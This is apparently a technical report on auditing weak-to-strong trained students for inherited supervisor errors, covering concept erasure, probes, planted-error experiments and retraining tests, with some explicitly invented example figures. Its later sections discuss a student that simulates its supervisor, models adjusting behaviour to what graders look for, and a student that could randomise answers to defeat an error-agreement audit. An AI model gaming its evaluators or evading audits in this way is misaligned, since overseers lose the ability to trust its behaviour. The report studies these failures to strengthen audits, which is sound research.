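$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac1{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x),\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac1{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac1{k_x-1}$$

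Here D is the set of questions, p̄ is the average probability a model gives to the right answer, and kₓ is the number of options for question x. If all questions are yes/no and only each model's top answer is counted, CAPA equals κ.

By this measure, the more alike a supervisor and its student were before the student trained on weak labels, the less the student gained from those labels (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two). Some of the overlap in mistakes therefore exists before the student receives any weak labels. Among 130 public models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes. If that continues, the baseline for error agreement will rise, and mistakes inherited from the supervisor will be harder to tell apart from those the two models already shared.

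### How much weak-to-strong students copy

Burns and colleagues (2023) found that students given ordinary training on weak labels had consistently high agreement with their supervisor, often noticeably above the supervisor's own accuracy. They took this as a sign of imitation. On a yes/no task, agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy exactly when the student shares more mistakes with the supervisor than it makes on its own. The clean-trained student in the table also meets this condition, so agreement above the supervisor's accuracy is weaker evidence of imitation than it appears.

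Burns and colleagues also measured agreement separately for questions the supervisor got right and questions it got wrong. Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. The paper suggests that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of other, smaller models, at least with limited data. Part of the trend could also arise because a more capable student will make fewer mistakes on any set of questions, including the ones its supervisor got wrong. Comparing each student with a clean-trained model of the same size would separate the two explanations.

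Their best method on language tasks, the auxiliary confidence loss, rewards the student for trusting its own answers:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, f(x) is the student's probability for "yes", f_w(x) is the supervisor's, and f̂(x) is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rises to between 0.5 and 0.75 over the first fifth of training. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It also lowered agreement, mostly on the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which on a yes/no task means the student corrected more than half of its supervisor's mistakes. None of this involved erasure, so an eraser ought to beat a student trained with the confidence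 loss, not just an ordinarily trained one.

Copying also increased during training. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy on clean labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on clean labels peaked gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than using the weak labels to decide when to stop. With the confidence loss, the advantage of clean-label stopping over weak-label stopping shrank to about 5 points.

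Later theory has found the same pattern in simpler models. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a small neural network trained on labels from a linear one. With plenty of data, the student corrects its supervisor's labels early on, but further training can make it worse. However, the linear students studied by Zeinalpour and Najafi can outperform their teachers even after training to convergence. An audit should therefore compare the erased and original students after the same amount of training. If one of them stopped earlier, that alone could explain its lower error agreement.

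### Supervisors with simulated errors

Burns and colleagues also replaced the weak supervisor with artificial ones to see how the kind of error affects copying. One was a linear classifier that used only some of the features in a model's representation of science questions. The student, a linear classifier that used all the features, could imitate this supervisor perfectly. It barely improved on the supervisor and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right. When they instead flipped clean labels at random until the labels were as accurate as the supervisor's, the student did substantially better than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor the student could imitate, the student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, filtering out the random errors but learning the predictable ones.

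This suggests also comparing the erased student with one trained on clean labels in which a random 20% of each true class is flipped. These labels are as accurate as the supervisor's, but their errors follow no pattern that a student could learn. If the eraser has removed everything the student can use to predict E, the erased student should do about as well as the student trained on these flipped labels. The clean-trained student is a less exact benchmark because its labels contain no errors.

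At the other extreme, they made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to the end of every question. PGR fell from about 0.2 on the unmodified tasks to 0.002, and with the confidence loss it fell from 0.8 to 0.046. Training such a student would be a good positive control for an audit, because its error agreement should be close to 100%. If the auditor measures a much lower value, something is wrong with the measurement.

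### Confident mistakes where the supervisor was unsure

A student's worst mistakes may not be copies. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for cases where the strong model is confidently wrong and the weak model is unsure. They used preference data, in which a person has marked the better of two responses to a prompt. A model's confidence in the better response is

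$$C=\sigma\big(\ell(\text{better})-\ell(\text{worse})\big)$$

where ℓ is the average log probability per token and σ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. Their metric, blind-spot deception, is the share of the strong model's errors for which its confidence is below 0.25 while the weak model's is between 0.25 and 0.75. (The name is misleading, since the metric involves no intent to deceive.)

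Osooli and colleagues tried four combinations of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two datasets. The share was between 0.2% and 4% when the strong model was trained by supervised fine-tuning, and between 1.9% and 45.7% when it was trained by reinforcement learning on the weak model's preferences. The weak model that led to the worst result differed between the datasets. The share also rose with the variance of the strong model's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over the eight settings. Some of that correlation is probably built in, because a model whose confidence always stays near 0.5 can never be confidently wrong. The researchers call their evidence exploratory, and all their models came from the Llama family.

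The metric complements error agreement because it doesn't require the supervisor to be wrong. An eraser could reduce copying but still leave the student making confident mistakes on items where the supervisor's label gave it little guidance. An auditor with the supervisor's probabilities can count these mistakes before and after erasure. The auditor should use the count as well as these mistakes' share of all errors, because correcting copied mistakes reduces total errors and can raise the share even if the count stays the same.

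### Planting a known mistake

With natural mistakes, the auditor can only estimate which ones the student inherited. A planted mistake removes this problem. *ErrOPD* studies teachers that cut lists short. In its main experiments, the teachers did this in about a fifth of their answers, while the students initially did it in at most one of 808 samples. Each student then learned by on-policy distillation, in which it writes its own answers and the teacher corrects them token by token. These experiments covered six student–teacher pairs from four model families.

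The result depended on the direction of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student that training minimised. Within 42 training steps, forward KL raised the students' error rates by 13 to 23 points, and reverse KL raised them by less than 0.05 points. Forward KL pushes the student towards whatever the teacher would choose at each point. Reverse KL, as the usual recipe estimates it, scores only the tokens the student itself produced, so a choice that the student almost never makes gets almost no correction. If the student makes the error with probability p and the teacher with probability q, the student's log-odds of making it move at approximately

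$$\dot z_{\text{forward}}=2\eta\,(q-p),\qquad \dot z_{\text{reverse}}=2\eta\,p(1-p)\,(\operatorname{logit}q-\operatorname{logit}p)$$

where η is the learning rate. For q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the forward push is about 50 times as strong. The researchers tested this explanation by scaling up the reverse-KL gradient at the error decision alone, to the size it has under forward KL. The students then learned the error in both model pairs they tried. (The formulas predict the direction of the effect but not its speed.)

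Reverse KL offers less protection than this suggests. In 3 of 8 runs with one model pair, the student came to make the error as often as the teacher over 210 steps. Students that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of their samples picked it up within 42 steps. The error could also spread through a related habit. One student often ran past the end of the list, and as the teacher corrected this habit, the student learned to close the list early.

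These teachers were larger than their students, the opposite of weak-to-strong training. The forward case is still the relevant one, because the cross-entropy loss on weak labels also pushes the student towards the supervisor's choices.

An auditor can adapt the design to an erased student:

1. Choose a pattern that the student can detect but that has nothing to do with the truth, such as the question mentioning a year. Check that a student trained on the ordinary weak labels doesn't already make the planned error unusually often on those questions.
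2. Change the weak label to "no" on every training question that mentions a year. This takes no clean labels, although some of the new labels will happen to be right.
3. Train one student on these labels and another on the original ones, with the same settings, and apply the eraser to the first.
4. Count the wrong "no" answers on test questions that mention a year and whose true answer is "yes".

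Suppose 250 of the invented example's test questions qualify. The ordinary student is wrong on 40 of them. The student with the planted error is wrong on 200 before erasure and 75 after it, so the eraser removed 125 of the 160 extra mistakes, or 78%. The remaining 35 put its error rate 14 percentage points above the ordinary student's, with an interval of about ±7 points if the two students' errors are independent. Question difficulty can't explain the gap, since both students answered the same questions and differed only in their labels.

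If the sample used to fit the eraser includes questions that mention a year, the test measures whether the eraser can remove a kind of mistake it was fitted on. If the sample excludes them, the test measures whether the erasure extends to new kinds of mistakes. This is closer to real use, because a small trusted sample won't contain every kind of mistake the supervisor makes. A single surface pattern is also easy to learn and possibly easy to erase, so it would be sensible to plant a subtler pattern as well, such as a combination of two features. Erasing either one would not prove that the supervisor's natural mistakes are gone.

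Several runs are necessary when each run either acquires the supervisor's error or doesn't. If each run has a 3 in 8 chance of acquiring it, the error will be absent from a single run more often than not, and from all of five runs about 10% of the time.

### Sampled answers and scores

A student can inherit an error that never appears in its most likely answer. In *ErrOPD*, the Qwen3 students that had learned to close lists early still gave almost perfectly valid answers under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The early close had a probability of about 20%, so it was never the top choice, but it appeared at about that rate under normal sampling. Greedy answers got worse on two other model families, so greedy testing can detect inherited errors, but not reliably. The paper recommends also measuring error rates on sampled outputs.

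Detecting a rare error takes many samples. If none of 3,000 samples contains the error, the 95% upper limit on its rate is still about 0.1%, roughly the rate at which students in *ErrOPD* began to pick it up under reverse KL. On yes/no tasks, the auditor can read the student's probabilities directly instead of sampling. The natural measure is the average probability that the student gives to the supervisor's wrong answers, which equals the expected error agreement under sampling.

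A model's scores can contain more information than its answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example with two classes, 0 and 1. The model's score for class 0 is always 0, and its score for class 1 is −2 when the true class is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model therefore always answers "class 0", which gives no information about the true class, but its score for class 1 identifies it exactly.

A student can also retain information about the supervisor's errors that its top answers don't reveal. Suppose a student always prefers the true answer, by a margin of 2 on items the supervisor got right and 1 on items it got wrong. Its top answers are all correct and its error agreement is zero, but anyone who sees the margins can identify all the supervisor's mistakes. Sampling gives the true answer 88% of the time at a margin of 2 and 73% at a margin of 1, so the sampled student repeats 27% of the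 supervisor's mistakes and is about 85% accurate overall.

Whether this matters depends on how people will use the student. A classifier that reports only its top answer would pass on none of the information. A reward model would pass on all of it, because it outputs the scores that another model trains to raise. So would a student that supervises a still larger model, if its probabilities serve as the labels. Burns and colleagues trained their students on their supervisors' probabilities for the language tasks.

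The auditor can test the scores with a probe that tries to predict E from the student's margin alone within each true class. The auditor then compares the result with the clean-trained student's, because that student will also have smaller margins on hard questions. On tasks with many answers, it also helps to check how often the supervisor's wrong answer ranks second when the student is right. Ravulapalli and Chadha used ranks in a similar way to study a small language model's errors. The correct answer ranked second in 12 of 232 errors early in training and in 43 of 193 near the end, a change that counting wrong answers would not have shown.

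## When decodable but unused information matters

The three tests in an audit can disagree. A probe may detect supervisor error in the erased student even though removing the trace changes none of the student's answers, or the student may repeat its supervisor's mistakes even though no probe detects a trace of them. Each test can be positive or negative, and only a few of the eight possible combinations have an obvious verdict.

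### A verdict for each combination

In the table, "readable" means a probe predicts E better from the erased student than from the clean-trained one. "Removal matters" means deleting the residue changes the student's answers more than a random edit of equal size. "Mistakes repeated" means the erased student's error agreement is higher than the clean-trained student's.

| Readable | Removal matters | Mistakes repeated | Verdict |
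| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | Fail. The student uses leftover supervisor information to copy mistakes. |
| yes | yes | no | Open. The student uses the information for something else, perhaps to avoid the mistakes. Check whether removal made it less accurate. |
| yes | no | yes | Fail. The student copies through a duplicate of the trace, or at another layer. |
| yes | no | no | Conditional pass. The information is unused for now, so run the retraining test described below. |
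| no | yes | yes | Fail. The edit removed something that the probes were too weak to find. |
| no | yes | no | Open. The edit probably damaged the student. Repeat it with a smaller edit and stronger probes. |
| no | no | yes | Fail. The student copies by a route that neither the probes nor the edit reached. |
| no | no | no | Pass, for these probes, this kind of data and this version of the student. |

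Every row with repeated mistakes fails, because erasing E is meant to stop the student from repeating them. The other two tests mostly help explain how the copying happens.

A "no" in the last column needs evidence, just as a "yes" does. With 1,000 supervisor mistakes in the test set, the gap in error agreement between two students has a 95% interval of about ±4 points. If the measured gap is zero, the true gap could therefore still be 4 points, which would lower the invented student's PGR by 0.08. If that is too much, the auditor needs more clean labels before writing "no".

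### Copying that no probe detected

Repeated mistakes without a readable trace look like a paradox, but in a yes/no task the student's own answer is already a probe. Take the balanced sample, in which the supervisor got half the items wrong, and guess "supervisor error" whenever the student's answer is wrong. If the student is wrong on a share a of the supervisor's mistakes and a share b of the other items, this guess is right on

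$$\tfrac12\,(a+1-b)=50\%+\frac{a-b}{2}$$

of the sample. The invented erased student is wrong on 60% of the supervisor's mistakes and 3.75% of the rest, so the guess scores 78%. For the clean-trained student (40% and 2.5%) it scores 69%.

The network with 10 hidden units, by contrast, reached only 71% on the erased student and 66% on the clean-trained one. In a real audit, such figures would prove that the probes had missed information that can be recovered from the student's answers, which could easily happen with 800 training items and thousands of inputs. The auditor should run this check before trusting any negative probe result, and include the student's answer and its margin among the probe's inputs.

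Case A of the removal experiment has the same problem. The auditor stopped removing the residue when new probes detected no more of it in the erased student than in the clean-trained one. The erased student still repeated 50% of the supervisor's mistakes, compared with 40% for the clean-trained student, so half of the original 20-point surplus remained.

In principle, copying must therefore leave some readable information, at least at the output. But the surplus might not come from the weak labels. If the clean-trained student trained for longer or on different items, that alone could make the two students' mistakes differ.

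### Errors that the student doesn't pass on

The best argument for leaving unused information alone comes from the linear theory in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. The student there has a fixed set of features and fits a weighted sum of them to the supervisor's answers by least squares. The supervisor's answers are the truth plus an error e. The student can reproduce only patterns that its features can express, so the error splits into a part inside their reach, e∥, and a part outside it, e⊥. With ‖·‖² for the average squared size of an error, the two models' errors are

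$$\text{supervisor}=\|e_\parallel\|^2+\|e_\perp\|^2,\qquad \text{student}=A+\|e_\parallel\|^2$$

where A is the error the student would make even with clean labels, because part of the truth also lies outside its reach. The student inherits all of e∥ and none of e⊥, and it beats its supervisor exactly when ‖e⊥‖² is larger than A.

The numbers 3 and 6 at the start of the report come from this formula. The supervisors' errors have an average squared size of 4 along one direction and 1 along another, so their total error is 5, and A is 2. If the student's features can't express the first direction, the student's error is 2 + 1 = 3. If they can express the first direction but not the second, the student's error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisors' 5.

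The theory supports the claim that only transmitted errors matter. It doesn't quite cover information that is decodable but unused, so it doesn't show that an auditor can ignore such information. For this student, a linear probe on the same features finds only information that the student uses. It can read e∥, which the student passes on in full, but nothing of e⊥.

The two come apart when something restrains the student's training, such as a penalty on large weights. Suppose that the direction with the 4 is within the student's reach, that the truth has no component along it, and that the penalty shrinks the student's response there to a tenth. The student then passes on a hundredth of the squared error, 0.04, and its total error is 2.04 instead of 6. A probe without a penalty could still read the whole error from the same features. (With a penalty the exact formula also gains a cross term,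 through which the supervisor's errors can partly cancel the bias that the shrinking causes.)

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed this kind of restraint when teacher and student are both ridge regressions, meaning linear models with a penalty on the squared weights. If the teacher's penalty is below its optimum, the teacher fits noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can filter some of it out. If the teacher's penalty is at or above the optimum, the student can never outperform the teacher. A student with no penalty and more examples than dimensions reproduces its teacher. So the same trace can be harmless or harmful depending on a training setting, and someone who later fine-tunes the student may change that setting.

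### Why unlabelled data can't settle it

Answers on unlabelled items can't show which errors a student inherits, as mentioned earlier, and a small example from *Accuracy Is Not Value* makes the reason clear. Let u, z and v be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. One supervisor answers 2u + z + v. The student's features can express u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. Now consider two possible truths:

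| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Student's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | +3 |

The two rows have the same inputs and the same answers from both models. So any method that uses no clean labels must get the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds.

What the unlabelled data lack is a single quantity per supervisor. If g is the supervisor's answer, s the student's and f the truth, then

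$$\text{gain}=\|g\|^2-\|s\|^2-2\,\langle f,\,g-s\rangle$$

and anyone can measure the first two terms. The last is the average product of the truth and the disagreement between the two models. On a yes/no task the equivalent question is which model is right when they disagree. The invented copying student disagrees with its supervisor on 1,100 of the 10,000 items, so clean labels for those 1,100 are enough to measure its gain exactly. Counting repeated mistakes takes more, since those are all among the items on which the models agree.

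The number of clean labels needed to choose among several supervisors grows with the number of supervisors that remain hard to tell apart, not with the size of the student's representation. These results assume squared loss and students that are linear in their labels. Fine-tuning a whole language model breaks the linearity assumption, so for real students the theory is a guide to what could happen.

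### Putting unused information to work

Unused information can also be worth keeping. As described earlier, Burns and colleagues could read the truth from the strong model more accurately after training it on weak labels (78%, up from 72%). They relate this to earlier research on misleading cues, in which models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers but represented the intended concept surprisingly well. They suggest training on weak labels first, then fitting a simple probe to the resulting activations. An auditor with a small trusted sample could do that, unless overly aggressive erasure had already removed information about the truth along with E.

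Information about the supervisor's mistakes can be useful too. In a yes/no task, anyone who knows the weak label and E can work out the true label. Even a poor guess at E helps. Suppose a filter flags 71% of the supervisor's 2,000 mistakes and, wrongly, 29% of its 8,000 correct labels. Discarding every flagged item leaves 6,260 labels, of which 91% are right, compared with 80% before. Flipping the flagged labels instead would lower the accuracy of the full set to 71%, because most of the flagged labels were correct.

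*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) describes such a filter. It is a small network trained to predict whether a weak teacher's answer is right from the teacher's last-layer activations at the answer's final token. Its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.92, depending on the subject. For general-knowledge questions, they trained the filter on one labelled benchmark, applied it unchanged to five others, and trained students on the answers it rated most likely to be right. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 teacher that scored 43.1%, a 13-billion-parameter student reached 74.7% from randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% from the filtered ones and 81.2% from clean ones. The filter needs labelled data from a related task, and it worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

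Wen and colleagues' AI agents found a method that models the supervisor's errors explicitly. It goes roughly like this:

1. Ask the untrained strong model each question through several prompts, and record how strongly and how consistently it prefers one answer.
2. Fit a model of the supervisor's error rates that depends on the item. Its inputs are the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, the stability of that preference across prompts, and whether the two models agree.
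3. Combine the supervisor's label with the strong model's preference by Bayes' rule. Where the supervisor is unreliable, the result leans on the strong model.
4. Train the student on these corrected labels, re-estimate the error rates with the student's predictions, and repeat once.

This method reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat-preference data but brought no clear gain in the production trial on Claude Sonnet 4. There, the strong model's preferences on the comparisons were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences badly, since they tried only a single-token forced choice between two answers.

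Correcting labels with probes can also fail. EleutherAI tried it without success, dropping the 10% of training items on which a probe disagreed most with the weak label. The agents' probe-based filter reached a PGR of 0.75, but it discarded half the data and used three other signals, including whether similar items had the same label. The agents could submit to the scoring server without limit, so part of that 0.75 may come from selection on the test set.

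Disagreement with a probe is a poor filter, probably because a probe trained on weak labels learns the supervisor's regular mistakes along with the truth. The filter then removes random mistakes, which the probe disagrees with, and keeps the regular ones that a student would copy. The network in *Trust Functions* avoided this problem because it learned from clean labels which answers were right.

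Neither of the successful methods requires the finished student to retain information about E. One uses the supervisor's activations, and the other uses an error model that is separate from the student and discarded after training. Developers can therefore use everything they know about the supervisor's mistakes to correct labels and still erase E from the student afterwards.

### A student that could simulate its supervisor

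The main argument for treating the unused trace as a danger goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. Part of the model, called the reporter, must answer people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to judge.

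Two different reporters do equally well on that training data. The direct translator answers from the model's internal information about the vault, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when something happens that a person couldn't detect, such as skilful tampering with a camera. If people make mistakes in the training labels, the simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues set that problem aside and focus on error-free labels, but weak-to-strong training deliberately uses labels with many errors.

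The invented example shows how much the training objective favours simulation. A student that predicts only the truth can't predict which 20% of the labels are wrong, so its average loss on the weak labels is at least 0.72 bits per item, while a student that predicts the supervisor perfectly can reach zero. A student that already represents E but doesn't use it has most of what it needs to eliminate that extra loss. Limited data, early stopping or a strong prior towards the truth may have kept it from doing so, but those conditions may not hold during the next round of training.

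Recent work gives some reason to think that reward can teach a language model to use the information it has about its graders. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen became more common during some reinforcement learning of o3 and newer models, although that training was aimed at capabilities. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give a model opposing beliefs about what its grader prefers and check whether its behaviour follows. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. These examples involve models that reason about a grader, which is quite different from a classifier inheriting its supervisor's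 blind spots. But an auditor could adapt the experiment of Højmark and colleagues by training the student to believe that its supervisor now judges some kind of question differently. If this changes the student's answers to those questions, the student is using its information about the supervisor.

Training directly against the audit would be a mistake. In its contest on this problem, the Alignment Research Center considered rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, on the theory that a human simulator is predictable. But a simulator could defeat this by using the rest of the model's state as a random seed to choose among things a person might believe. In the same way, a student penalised for sharing its supervisor's errors could learn to randomise among answers its supervisor might plausibly give, which would lower the measured agreement without making the student more truthful.

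### Hidden features and erased concepts that come back

*Hidden not Deleted* shows, in models small enough to understand fully, that a small change can make an unused trace usable. Each model compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions. The researchers then trained the output for B to stay near zero while keeping the encoder fixed. Across 100 such models, the output detected B with an AUROC of 0.505, which is chance. Restoring a single number, the bias of that output, to its old value raised the AUROC to 0.815. The signal for B had remained in the model, below the threshold at which the output switches on.

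The recovery was partial. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the restored output caught 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. The recovery also depended on having saved the old bias. A cruder repair, which took the absolute value of the suppressed score, increased the output mostly on inputs where B was absent, so an auditor who looked only for a bigger response would have wrongly reported a recovery.

When the researchers also trained the encoder, restoring the bias no longer worked (0.501), and a linear probe on the four hidden numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A probe made of boosted decision trees still scored 0.722, down from 0.931, but adding noise equal to a tenth of the activations' original size lowered its score to 0.502. The trace therefore survived the suppression only as fine detail that slight noise destroys. That kind of trace would be much harder for a student model to use than one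 a single bias could expose.

Most of the weakening came from training the other 15 outputs. Even with no loss on B's own output, B's contribution to the hidden numbers shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025. In these models B is independent of the other features, so it only interferes with reconstructing them. E is related to a student's task because it correlates with difficulty and is part of every weak label, so there is less reason to expect further training to weaken it.

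Further training can also have the opposite effect. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on", and then erased one clause by each of three methods. Gradient ascent reverses training on the unwanted clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to strengthen the clause and subtracts the resulting change in weights. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They tuned each method until the network no longer recognised the clause at all but still recognised the others, and then resumed training for up to 60 epochs. The table gives the median number of epochs until the network again caught 80% of the erased cases, among the networks that got that far:

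| Erasure method | Trained on the erased clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on unrelated clauses only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

With two of the three methods, the clause often came back even though the later training included no examples of it. Those methods had barely moved the weights during erasure, and for the task-vector method, which Kodama and colleagues examined most closely, the later training moved them back along almost exactly the same path. Distillation held up better because it had built a different network.

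Language models behave similarly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data containing none of the forgotten material tends to bring that material back, and traces the effect to similar sentence structure. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) erased a fact about the Eiffel Tower from small models and then erased only unrelated facts. In Qwen2-0.5B, the loss on the Eiffel fact fell from 8.91 nats to 5.21 and then 4.85, compared with 0.05 before any erasure. This is a small recovery in probability, from about 0.01% to 0.8%, compared with 95% in the untouched model.

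In all these experiments, researchers erased a specific fact or concept that the model had once expressed. Supervisor error is more diffuse, and no published experiment shows it coming back after erasure.

### A short retraining test

In the verdict table row where E is readable but nothing else is wrong, the auditor can try to make the student use E. Three kinds of change seem most likely to work.

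- **Further training.** This matters most if the new labels come from the same supervisor, since they reward copying.
- **A new output layer.** Belrose and colleagues saw much of the gender gap in an erased BERT return after they refitted only the classifier on top.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A student that answers from the truth on familiar questions may fall back on its supervisor's habits where the truth is harder to work out.

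The mix of inputs also affects what a student learns from a weak teacher. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proves for linear models that if the student's data and the teacher's data contain different shares of minority cases, the student may fail to beat its teacher even with unlimited data. If a student will be retrained on a new population, the audit should use data from that population.

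The test needs a comparison model, because any capable model will pick up some of the supervisor's mistakes from fresh weak labels. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models of knowledge graphs, scores a forgetting method against a model that never saw the forgotten facts and receives the same fine-tuning. For E that role falls to the clean-trained student, with the same kind of eraser applied to it. The procedure is then:

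1. Take 500 items that neither student has seen, with the supervisor's labels. This costs no clean labels.
2. Give both students the same brief training on them, once with all layers free and once with only a new output layer. Keep any projection eraser in place.
3. Repeat with 500 items from an unrelated task, written in the same question format, since similar structure seems to matter.
4. After each run, measure error agreement on the usual test items, and run the probes again.
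5. Record the gap between the students at several points during training, because a slow return and a fast one mean different things.

The retraining and test items must be different. *When Forgotten Facts Return* describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on some forgotten facts restored others that weren't in the fine-tuning data. If the erased student starts to repeat mistakes on questions it has never seen labelled, and does so more readily than the clean-trained student, it is using information it had before retraining.

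Suppose a better eraser has lowered the invented student's error agreement from 62% to 42%, against 40% for the clean-trained student. The test might give these invented results:

| | Erased student | Clean-trained student | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before retraining | 42% | 40% | 2 points |
| After 500 unrelated items | 43% | 40% | 3 points |
| New output layer, 500 weak labels | 49% | 42% | 7 points |
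| All layers, 500 weak labels | 56% | 44% | 12 points |

With 1,000 supervisor mistakes in the test set, the interval around a change in the gap is at most about ±6 points. The unrelated items had no detectable effect, and the result for the new output layer is inconclusive. Retraining all layers clearly brought back copying, restoring 10 of the 20 points that erasure had removed, after subtracting what the comparison model picked up. This student would therefore be safe to use as it is, but unsafe to keep training on the same supervisor's labels.

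A passing result no longer counts once the student changes. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* argues for repeating the check after every later edit, because edits that seem unrelated to the erased fact can restore it. The check is practical to repeat because it reuses the clean labels from the original audit, although reusing them for many decisions gradually makes the test set less independent.

### The cost of erasing more

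Instead of testing repeatedly, an auditor can erase until the trace is gone, but this can reduce accuracy. In the toy models of *Hidden not Deleted*, LEACE reduced detection of B to chance but more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.044, because A shares B's axis. Suppressing only the output for B left the error on A unchanged, but a single bias could undo that edit. The truth and the supervisor's answer probably also overlap in a weak-to-strong student, though less than A and B do.

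Further erasure of an unused trace can only help in the future. In the invented retraining test, the copying that came back would lower accuracy by 2 points (10% of 2,000 mistakes, out of 10,000 items). If another round of erasure lowers accuracy by half a point now, it is worthwhile only if the chance that someone retrains the student in that way is above one in four. That assumes every mistake matters equally. If the supervisor's blind spots are in dangerous places, a much smaller chance would justify the erasure. If the developers can guarantee that nobody will retrain the student, the sensible choice is to leave the trace alone.

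The student's accuracy can stay the same while the truth becomes harder to read from its activations. To check for this, the auditor can train a new linear probe for the clean label after each extra round of erasure. If the probe's accuracy falls, the eraser is destroying knowledge that the student's developers could still have extracted.

Training a new student may be better than erasing more from the old one. Kodama and colleagues' results favour building a new network from data without the unwanted concept over editing the existing network. For a weak-to-strong student, that would mean training a fresh copy of the strong model on labels that a filter like the one in *Trust Functions* marks as reliable. The new student would still learn any labelling mistakes the filter missed, and it would need its own audit.
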